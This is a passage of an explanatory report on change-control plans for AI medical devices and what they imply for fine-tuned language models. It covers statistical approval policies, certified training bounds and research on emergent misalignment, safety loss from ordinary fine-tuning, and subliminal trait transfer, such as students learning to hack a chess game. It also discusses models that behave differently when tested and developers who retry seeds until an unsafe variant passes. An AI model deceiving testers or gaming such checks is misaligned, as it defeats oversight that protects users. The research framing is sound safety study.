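Dabek and colleagues call the low use of the plans a possible "missed opportunity" and attribute it to "unidentified barriers". They found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, so inexperience with the FDA is probably not the main barrier.

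A more likely reason is uncertainty about whether a plan saves time. In Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, Joshua Oyster, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said many companies were waiting to see how others fared. The FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss a proposed plan with it before they apply, and Oyster questioned whether a plan would save any time if it required an extra round of discussion. He also said it was unclear how many changes the FDA would accept in a plan that should contain only "a limited number". BioWorld reported that two trade associations objected in November 2024 to the limits on the scope of changes in the FDA's draft guidance for all kinds of devices.

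For some changes, manufacturers can instead file a Special 510(k), a shorter submission for certain modifications to a company's own device. In the second quarter of 2026, the FDA took a median of 29 days to decide on the 12 Special 510(k)s for AI-enabled devices, compared with 170.5 days for traditional ones, according to Innolitics. The changes included a new version of a mammography model and the extension of a brain-scan product to adolescents. A plan generally couldn't cover the extension, because it adds patients to the indications for use. The median applies only to changes that qualified for the shorter route, so it doesn't mean that any retrained model could get clearance in a month. Still, a company that expects one or two such changes may reasonably prefer to file a Special 510(k) for each rather than prepare a plan in advance.

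A plan also requires foresight, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that manufacturers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate the changes they will want to make. Caption Health's first product with a plan is an example, since the manufacturer later filed a 510(k) that included a change to the plan itself, according to Innolitics' summary of the filing. Some manufacturers may also have no use for a plan because they don't intend to retrain.

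These reasons depend on how slowly medical devices change. A company that updates its product twice a year can tolerate a 29-day wait, but the same wait would be unworkable for a service that fine-tunes a language model for each new customer. Such a service would gain much more from advance authorization, so low demand among device makers isn't a good reason to expect low demand among AI developers.

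### Plans outside the United States

Regulators elsewhere are adopting the idea, though most are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators working to align their rules, finalized its technical document on change plans. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that the document sets out principles for agencies that want to write their own rules and lists what a manufacturer's plan should contain. According to Medmarc, the document assumes that a device will keep its original intended use through all planned changes. This is also the FDA's most important limit.

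Canada and the United Kingdom joined the FDA in publishing five principles for change plans for machine-learning devices. Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices In Collaboration With Canada And UK* describes the principles as a foundation for harmonizing the three countries' rules. Australia's regulator has issued draft guidance.

The EU's AI Act already allows something similar. A substantially modified high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the EU's legal requirements. The Act makes an exception for changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A manufacturer therefore can't be sure whether an entry as broad as "a different model architecture" would qualify.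 A proposed reform would add change plans to the EU's medical device law as well.

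## What mathematics can guarantee about many changed versions

A change plan puts every update through the same test, so the device's safety depends on how that test performs over many uses. An acceptance criterion that is sensible for one update can let a device get steadily worse over dozens. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), soon after the FDA published its 2019 discussion paper, which did not specify how a protocol should decide which updates to accept.

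### How small losses add up

Suppose a device has a sensitivity of 90%, and each update may be up to 1 percentage point worse than the version before it. The first update can have a sensitivity of 89%, the second 88% and the tenth 80%, and every one of them passes. If each update must instead be within 1 point of the original device, the tenth can't fall below 89%. With *p*₀ for the original's performance, *p*ₖ for performance after *k* updates and *m* for the non-inferiority margin, the two rules give:

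compared with the previous version: *p*ₖ ≥ *p*₀ − *k* × *m*

compared with the original: *p*ₖ ≥ *p*₀ − *m*

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one that passed. Feng and colleagues considered the risk greater for software, because a manufacturer can release updates quickly and design each one after seeing earlier results.

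The simulations covered several approval policies for a device that sorts patients into two groups. An update was acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity was more than 5 percentage points below the reference version's, and at least one was higher than the reference version's. The policies differed mainly in which version they used as the reference. One policy, called BAC, compared each update with every version approved so far and also limited the expected number of bad approvals.

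In the first simulation, each model the manufacturer proposed was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse switched each time. Each proposal was acceptable by itself, but any two in a row lowered both measures. In the second simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between getting worse for ten rounds and getting better for ten.

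| Policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rising and falling |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original device | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions (BAC) | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the latest version let through about nine updates, which together lowered sensitivity by 7 points and specificity by almost as much. Comparing each update with the original version prevented this. But in the second simulation, once the device had improved well beyond the original, almost any later model could pass, including many worse than the version in use.

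The FDA recommends comparing an update with both the original and the most recent version. This is better than either comparison alone, but it still allows performance to decline gradually after it has improved. If each comparison allows a 1-point loss and updates have raised a device's performance from 80% to 90%, later updates could lower it one point at a time to 79% without failing either comparison. Comparing each update with every approved version would stop the decline at 89%.

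Stricter policies can delay good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer whose every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole period under BAC and 79.0% under a policy of approving everything, because BAC required more evidence before accepting each update.

BAC also assumes that the patient population stays similar over time. In a simulation where the ranking of the models kept changing, it ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, against 77.3% for the unchanged original model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) designs policies for changing populations. Even with a stable population, Feng and colleagues could not control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggested that experts might review the device thoroughly every couple of years and leave the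 updates in between to an automatic policy.

### Sharing out the chance of error

Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes a borderline update 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten such updates passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the ten tests, allowing each a 0.5% chance of error. BAC also sets a total allowance for error. It uses part of this allowance on each new proposal and restores that part after a fixed number of rounds, so the limit applies to any recent period, not to the whole life of the device.

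This arithmetic assumes fresh test data for each update. Good medical test data is expensive, so manufacturers would like to reuse it, but developers learn something about the test set from each result. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) showed how much harm reuse can do. Four of the paper's six authors worked at the FDA. In one simulation, the original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases, learned only whether each one passed, and went further in the same direction whenever a change passed.

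With no correction for reuse, the procedure approved at least one inferior update in 75% of runs. The model's AUC appeared to rise by at least 0.02 on the test but actually fell by 0.025 on average. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Fifty pass-or-fail results, each only one bit of information, were enough to make the test badly misleading.

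Feng and colleagues correct for this by counting all the models the developer might have proposed. There is one possible first model, two possible second models (one if the first passes and one if it fails), four possible third models, and so on. For *T* updates that makes 2*ᵀ* − 1 models, or 32,767 for fifteen updates. Dividing the budget equally among them is safe, but each test's share is so small that many good updates fail.

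The better procedures reuse the error budget. When an update passes, its share of the budget goes to later tests. This can't make a first wrong approval more likely, because if the approval was correct, the share wasn't needed, and if it was wrong, the first error has already happened. One version also requires the developer to write down in advance exactly how it would generate a series of hypothetical updates. The more closely the real updates resemble the planned ones, the more easily they pass.

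In a simulation with 800 test cases and fifteen mostly good updates, equal division approved two on average, simple recycling 4.5, and recycling with a written plan 5.5. The final models' average AUC was 0.75 under equal division and 0.80 with the plan. The procedures ranked in the same order on intensive care data, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure half an hour ahead. In the simulation with the misleading developer, all the procedures kept the chance of any bad approval at 10%. A plan made in advance therefore has statistical as well as legal value, but a customer who fine-tunes a language model on whatever data becomes available has no such plan.

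### Testing for rare failures

For a language model, the failure of interest may be something the model should almost never do, such as helping with a serious crime. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

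A model that passes 3,000 trials without a failure has a failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Such a model could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day if it answers a million requests a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions are not independent trials. Most importantly, the limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Suppose one request in 10,000 gives a model access to a company's files and a reason to hide what it does with them, and the model misbehaves every time. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain no such case about 74% of the time, so the model would usually pass. Testers can include more of these cases, but they have to think of them first, and a model that behaves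 differently when tested may pass anyway.

When many variants are tested, some unsafe ones may pass by luck. A variant that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If people create 1,000 such variants, about 50 will pass. Someone who wants a particular unsafe variant approved could also retrain it with different random seeds and test each version. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, if the results are independent. A rule against repeated attempts, like the FDA's limit on retesting a failed update, matters more when each attempt takes little effort.

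Running about 3.3 times as many trials on each variant fixes this problem. If every variant has to pass 9,900 trials instead of 3,000, a variant that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing them all. The chance that any of 1,000 such variants gets through is then about 5%, which is the standard previously applied to a single variant.

Reusing the same prompts requires a larger set. If developers learn only whether each variant passed, the counting argument used by Feng and colleagues allows for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 possible models over 1,000 tests. With about 700,000 prompts, the chance of approving any variant that fails more than 0.1% of the time would stay under 5%, even if developers adapted each variant to all the earlier results. That is a lot of prompts to write and keep secret, but far fewer than the 9.9 million needed to use a fresh set for each test.

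Variants that pass by luck are also mostly borderline, since one that fails 1% of the time has almost no chance of passing even 3,000 trials. But a variant whose bad behavior lies outside the sampled inputs can pass no matter how dangerous it is. If 1,000 variants share that behavior, all of them may pass, however many trials each one undergoes.

### Bounding everything that training can reach

A guarantee about a set of variants has to cover models that nobody has built, so proving it requires a description of the whole set. Researchers usually describe the set by giving a range for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

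They then calculate what the model could do with any parameters in those ranges. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest possible values through each step of the model's calculations. If the input is 2 and the first parameter, which multiplies it, is between 0.9 and 1.1, the result lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Multiplying by a second parameter with the same range gives a result between 1.62 and 2.42. After 30 such steps, the result could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 35.

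That widening is real, because some choice of parameters does produce each extreme. But interval arithmetic also adds widening that no choice of parameters produces. If a later step subtracts the first result from itself, the answer is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as unrelated and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. The bounds include every possible result, but they may also include many impossible ones. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes them as "sound, if generally loose".

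Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, applied this idea to training itself. They wanted to know how much damage someone could do by tampering with part of a training dataset. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, follows all the possible results at once:

1. It starts with the model's initial parameters, so each range contains a single value.
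2. For the next batch of training examples, it calculates the smallest and largest adjustment that training could make to each parameter. This calculation allows for any parameters in the current ranges and any permitted tampering with the examples.
3. It moves the lower end of each range by the most negative possible adjustment and the upper end by the most positive.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until training ends.

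The final ranges form a box that contains every model the training could have produced. The worst behavior in the box is therefore at least as bad as the worst that tampering could cause. If the worst behavior in the box is acceptable, so is every model the training could have produced.

The proof covers only training runs on altered copies of one known dataset, where the tamperer can change or replace only a limited number of examples, or change them only slightly. It also assumes that the order of the data, the initial parameters and the training settings stay fixed. A random seed typically affects the data order, and Choi and colleagues found that changing the seed alone could ruin a training run. A model that a customer fine-tunes on an entirely new dataset is well outside the proof's scope.

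A small experiment in a later paper shows how loose the bounds can be. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) trained a ten-parameter model on 128 examples and asked how far changing one label could move each parameter. They could check the answer by trying every possible change. An exact method, which treats the training run as one optimization problem, took 54 minutes and gave ranges with a combined width of 15.3. These ranges could not be narrower, because for every parameter some actual label change reached each end. Interval arithmetic took about two seconds and gave a combined width of 339.7, about 22 times too wide.

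The interval method can still give useful results for larger models when only a small part of the model changes. In one test, researchers took a small neural network that classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal and fine-tuned only its last layer to recognize a further abnormality. Up to about 600 of the 6,000 images in each batch could have the wrong label before the provable accuracy fell to that of the original model.

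Guarantees are much harder to obtain for larger models. Sosnin and colleagues found that adding layers or widening them generally weakened the guarantees, as did having more than two possible answers. A language model has many layers and chooses each piece of text from tens of thousands of options. The exact method would have to approximate cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in language model training, and it needed almost an hour for ten parameters.

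### Keeping updates inside a safe region

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start from the other end. Instead of working out where training might lead, they find a region of parameters in which every model is acceptable and then keep each update inside it. The training data no longer matters. The definition of a safe update procedure requires that, for every possible new dataset *D*,

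average of φ(model after training on *D*) ≤ δ

Here φ is a score for bad performance, such as the error rate on the original task, and δ is the highest acceptable average score. A change plan lacks a guarantee of this form.

To find the region, the method places a box around the current parameters and enlarges it, with a penalty that limits the growth whenever the worst-case score gets too high. Interval bound propagation is used to calculate that score. A separate calculation certifies the final box. A developer can then fine-tune the model by any method and move each parameter that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value. If the model has to retain several earlier tasks, the developer finds a box for each and keeps the parameters where the boxes overlap.

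Because the developer measures the worst-case score on a sample, the certificate needs a margin for chance. For a score between 0 and 1, *N* independent examples and an error probability β, the worst-case average on the sample must satisfy

sample average ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2*N*))

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so to certify an error rate of at most 20%, the developer needs a box whose worst-case error on the sample is at most 18.8%. The sample should be separate from the data used to find the box, for the same reason that a manufacturer keeps its test data away from its developers.

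The 5% chance of error applies once, to the whole box, so a thousand variants inside it need no larger sample than one does. This is a big advantage over separate tests when there are many variants. It also makes no difference whether someone chose the training data maliciously. An inspector with access to a variant's parameters could check whether it is in the box by comparing each parameter with its range.

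The experiments were much more modest than that prospect. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a small image classifier and the final part of a somewhat larger one. They also trained a single layer to recognize hate speech from embeddings, the lists of numbers that commercial language models produce to represent a text. They then updated that layer on five other datasets while guaranteeing a minimum accuracy on the original one. A similar experiment updated an English sentiment classifier for other languages. Neither experiment changed the language models themselves. The guarantees were useful, and the updated classifiers often performed about as well as those updated by a standard method without guarantees.

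A safe region can also be too small for a model to learn anything in. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a model whose parameters were confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on the new digits. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from the new task to decide which parameters could move, and froze about four-fifths of the rest. Without that data, similar adjustments achieved at most 39%. Results varied widely between runs, but the pattern makes sense because it is easier to leave room for a change if one knows roughly what it will be. This also supports listing changes in advance, as a change plan does.

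The main obstacle is again the looseness of interval bounds, which grows with the size of the network. In a deep network, the early layers may end up with almost no room to change, so the guarantee still holds but the model can hardly learn. Computing time was a smaller problem. Finding the box took about 13 seconds in the digit experiments, and certifying one takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model normally.

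Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present change plans as a possible use of their method. They say the FDA allows planned updates only if manufacturers can show beforehand that the updates are safe. The FDA's actual rule is less strict, since the manufacturer tests each device after changing it. A certified region could replace one of those tests, such as the check that sensitivity has not fallen.

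### Why accuracy is easier to certify than character

All these methods need a score that a computer can calculate from the model's outputs on specified examples. Accuracy works well because each example has a right answer. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, which builds on Abstract Gradient Training, also bounds the loss, a numerical measure of error, on individual examples. There is no agreed formula for scoring character. A developer could use the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, but this would measure only one disposition on one set of requests.

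The guarantee also applies only to an average. A model could meet a 1% failure limit while failing every time in a situation that makes up less than 1% of the examples. In the long replies and tasks where character often shows, each output becomes part of the next input. A proof would have to carry the bounds through the network for each new output, and they would probably become too wide to be useful long before the end of a conversation.

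If a few known parameters controlled a model's safety, a developer could freeze them and let customers change the rest. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four methods for finding such parameters, reasoning that a successful method should identify the same ones whichever collection of harmful requests it used.

With ten collections, the parameters common to all ten selections usually made up between 28% and 72% of those that appeared in any of them. For one method and model the figure was 1%, and Li and colleagues could not reproduce the results of another method. Overlap fell considerably when they removed parameters that were also important for ordinary requests. Requiring all ten selections to agree is a demanding standard, and most of these figures are far above chance, so the methods seem to find something related to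 safety. But they don't identify a stable set of parameters that a developer could freeze with confidence.

Avoiding the sensitive parameters at the start of training may not be enough either. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) considers fine-tuning whose first steps barely affect the directions in parameter space that matter for safety. It proves that, under certain conditions, the curvature of the path still bends later steps toward those directions and safety deteriorates. A certified box avoids this weakness because it limits where the parameters end up, whatever path they take, but it still needs a score for safety.

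Still, a guarantee can be useful without covering all of a model's character. Many AI services screen requests with a filter, and the hate speech classifier is a simple example. A developer might want to update it regularly for new slang or languages and still have it catch what it caught before. A certified region could guarantee a minimum accuracy on the original type of data through any number of updates, so evaluators could focus on behavior that has no such guarantee.

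For a separate filter, though, simpler methods give much the same protection. The developer could keep the old filter running beside the new one and block anything that either flags, though this would cause more false alarms. If only customers' changes are a concern, the developer can deny customers access to the filter. These alternatives don't work for a property that depends on the language model's own parameters, such as its tendency to refuse certain requests. A certified region would be most valuable for such a property, but the developer would have to certify changes throughout a large network, where interval bounds are loosest.

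## Experiments on how fine-tuning changes a model's character

A change plan for a device relies on three assumptions: that reviewers can tell from a change's stated purpose what else it might affect, that small changes have small effects, and that a model learns only what its training data contains. The FDA doesn't state these assumptions, but a reviewer who rejected them would have trouble deciding which tests to ask for. Researchers have tested versions of all three on language models.

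### A narrow purpose with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment.

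To measure the effect, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected many answers to each. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count.

The rate depended heavily on the questions. As Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards because they produced interesting behavior, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how broad the effect was. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and much less evident in two smaller Qwen models, according to Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language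 Models* (2025).

Two control datasets helped isolate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so neither training on code nor the flawed code by itself was enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching context gave the model an innocent explanation for writing such code.

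Dubiński and colleagues later found that the second control could also produce misaligned answers. After they trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when they surrounded the usual questions with text about preparing class materials, and almost never when they asked the plain questions. GPT-4o hardly showed this pattern, with a rate of 0.3%.

Researchers at OpenAI extended the original finding beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance and car maintenance, and on wrong answers in math and science. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while matching datasets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. They also produced the effect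 in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for inaccurate answers.

Their explanation is that some of the characters a model learns to imitate in pre-training would give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters, along with their other habits. On this account, the model learns the task partly by changing its assistant persona, so a reviewer who knows only the task can't predict the result.

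A company would list a planned change such as adapting the model to its own code, not "write insecure code," and the flaws in that code would go unnoticed. The share of bad examples needed to cause misalignment varies. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the code data. A dataset with that much insecure code would be unusual at a company that did any data review.

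Betley and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, also got unexpected results from data that looks harmless. In a later 2025 paper, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. Dubiński and colleagues report that the model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a question included the formatting instruction, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers about its name and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. The 90 examples made up less than 3% of the training data, and a person reading them one at a time would have had little reason to remove them, because the harmful information lay in the combination.

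### Models that barely change

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code, and counted only the difference between the two versions as emergent misalignment. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, did so with both random seeds. Three others did with only one seed, which fits Choi and colleagues' finding that the result of one training run poorly predicts the result of another using the same recipe.

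Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, and all 12 became misaligned on their benchmark. But the benchmark includes questions about safety and harm, so some of the measured misalignment may be the behavior the models were trained to show.

A November 2026 benchmark includes more recent models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user, and removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior they calculated how much of the available room for getting worse the model had used up:

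shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model's rate of deceptive answers rises from 50% to 70%, for example, the shift is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviors | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. This might mean that developers have made recent models more stable, but the evidence is weak. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method altered the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers, so another method might have changed it more. Gemma-4-31B looks stable on average but became considerably more deceptive. The researchers also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

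Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between the effect and model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a larger effect in larger models. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. All eight models became less coherent. In Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by about 27 percentage points, and the researchers could measure misalignment only in the answers that were still coherent.

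Even with good measurement, an average score can miss large changes in specific behaviors. Domingues and colleagues also scored every fine-tuned model on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Among pairs of models with the same score, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on those questions, despite a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that many studies of misalignment need stronger evidence before anyone bases deployment decisions or regulation on them. That seems right for the exact rates, which vary with the questions, the judge and the thresholds. The basic effect is harder to dismiss, since several groups have reproduced it against matched controls.

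This variation is a problem for reviewers because fine-tuning for the same stated purpose can leave one model almost unchanged and make another broadly misaligned. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that were better aligned before fine-tuning tended to deteriorate more. That may be because their scores had further to fall, but a high initial score did not mean a model would stay aligned.

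### Weaker refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model on popular datasets of everyday instructions. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests from categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibited. After one pass through one of these datasets, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of response to 31.8% of the requests. The figure for the original model was 1.8% in another of their tests, with a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

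The damage was greater for malware and fraud than for some other categories. Higher learning rates and smaller batches of examples generally made it worse. Adding 500 examples of proper refusals to the Alpaca data lowered the rate to 19.7%, but adding 1,000 did no better. Someone trying to remove a model's safeguards can do so much more thoroughly, and at little cost.

Later work has confirmed the basic result. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several studies in which benign examples weakened a model's safety training, and notes that such examples are hard to filter out. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same problem in models that process sound. After fine-tuning, those models could still detect harmful requests but refused them less often.

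This differs from emergent misalignment because the model complies with bad requests instead of volunteering bad ideas. It may matter more for ordinary customers, who rarely train on deliberately wrong answers. Reassuringly, the matching datasets of good answers in Domingues and colleagues' benchmark caused almost no increase in bad behavior. But those answers came from a controlled experiment, and a customer's data may be less tidy.

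### Few trained parameters, large effects

The second assumption, that small changes have small effects, depends on how one measures the size of a change. One measure is the number of parameters that training adjusts. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated how few adjusted parameters could produce emergent misalignment.

They used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's original parameters. For a table of parameters *W*₀, the fine-tuned version is:

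*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) × *B* × *A*

Here *B* is a tall, thin table with *r* columns and *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows. The number *r* is called the rank, and α is a scaling factor chosen by the developer. If *W*₀ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million parameters. With a rank of 1, *B* and *A* together have only 10,000.

According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the work, a single rank-1 addition to one of a model's tables of weights was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues also produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter model, they reached a misalignment rate of 40%, and 99% of the model's answers stayed coherent. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect with a rank-1 addition to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice.

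A rule that limited the number of trained parameters would therefore offer little protection. But training only a few parameters can still produce a large change. A rank-1 addition is one column multiplied by one row, which fills the whole table, so it can alter all 25 million entries at once. Rao and colleagues also multiplied their rank-1 addition by 256, compared with 2 for a rank-32 version. Such an update might well fall outside a certified region, which limits how far each parameter may move.

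Limiting the distance could have a drawback. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that a model needs a smaller parameter change to become generally misaligned than to become misaligned on only one subject. If that holds widely, a limit on distance might rule out the narrow change and still permit the broad one. The limit would have to come with proof that models within it behave acceptably, which nobody can yet provide for a large language model.

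Developers can also limit the amount of training, and the evidence for this approach is more encouraging. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout the insecure-code training, which lasted about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 with no detectable misalignment, then deteriorated sharply. Seven runs produced misalignment, and in those runs the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last copy saved before misalignment appeared. The misalignment therefore often came from continuing to train models that had already learned most of the task.

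This pattern does not hold for every dataset. No copy trained on medical advice both learned 90% of the task and behaved well on the main benchmark. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong examples of runs that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. Behavior can also deteriorate abruptly, so a developer can't rely on a good result at step 8 to predict how the model will behave at step 12.

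### What inspecting the data can miss

Data inspection would catch much of what caused the most dramatic results above, since a competent reviewer would reject thousands of answers containing insecure code or reckless medical advice. But the third assumption is stronger. Under it, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with the data can rule out the model learning other lessons from it.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the sequences. The student then named owls as its favorite animal more often. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1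 models, and that Cloud and colleagues also found it in a small Qwen model.

The transfer happened only when the teacher and the student came from the same base model. For example, a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical argument, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. A simplified version follows.

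Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount *d*. For a given input, let *J* describe how the model's output responds to small parameter changes. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about *J d*. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to *JᵀJ d*. To see whether that step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by *d*:

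*dᵀJᵀJ d* = ‖*J d*‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Training on number sequences can therefore move the student toward a teacher that prefers owls. If the two models start with different parameters, *J* and *d* no longer match and the argument fails. Even when the argument applies, it gives only the direction of the step, so the student may acquire very little of the trait.

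Traits more complicated than a harmless fondness for owls can also pass between models. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. A student model trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, they steered a teacher model to cheat at a computer chess game by hacking it, then trained students on number sequences the teacher generated. The students tried to hack the game in 58.3% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

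The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which carry more information than the text itself. Some of the study's other transfers also depended on these probabilities. But the letter-counting student learned from ordinary text, so an inspector who read every answer would have had the same information as the student and still no reason to expect the result.

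Other researchers consider the effect fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the rank used in LoRA and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% when given none. The original model named them in 8.9%. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a preference passed to the student mainly when adding a single fixed direction to the model's internal activity could produce it. This method failed for four animals, and students did not learn to prefer those animals.

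Tang and colleagues, by contrast, observed transfer without LoRA, and between models that did not share a starting point. They ran thousands of experiments on small models and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did:

| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
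| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

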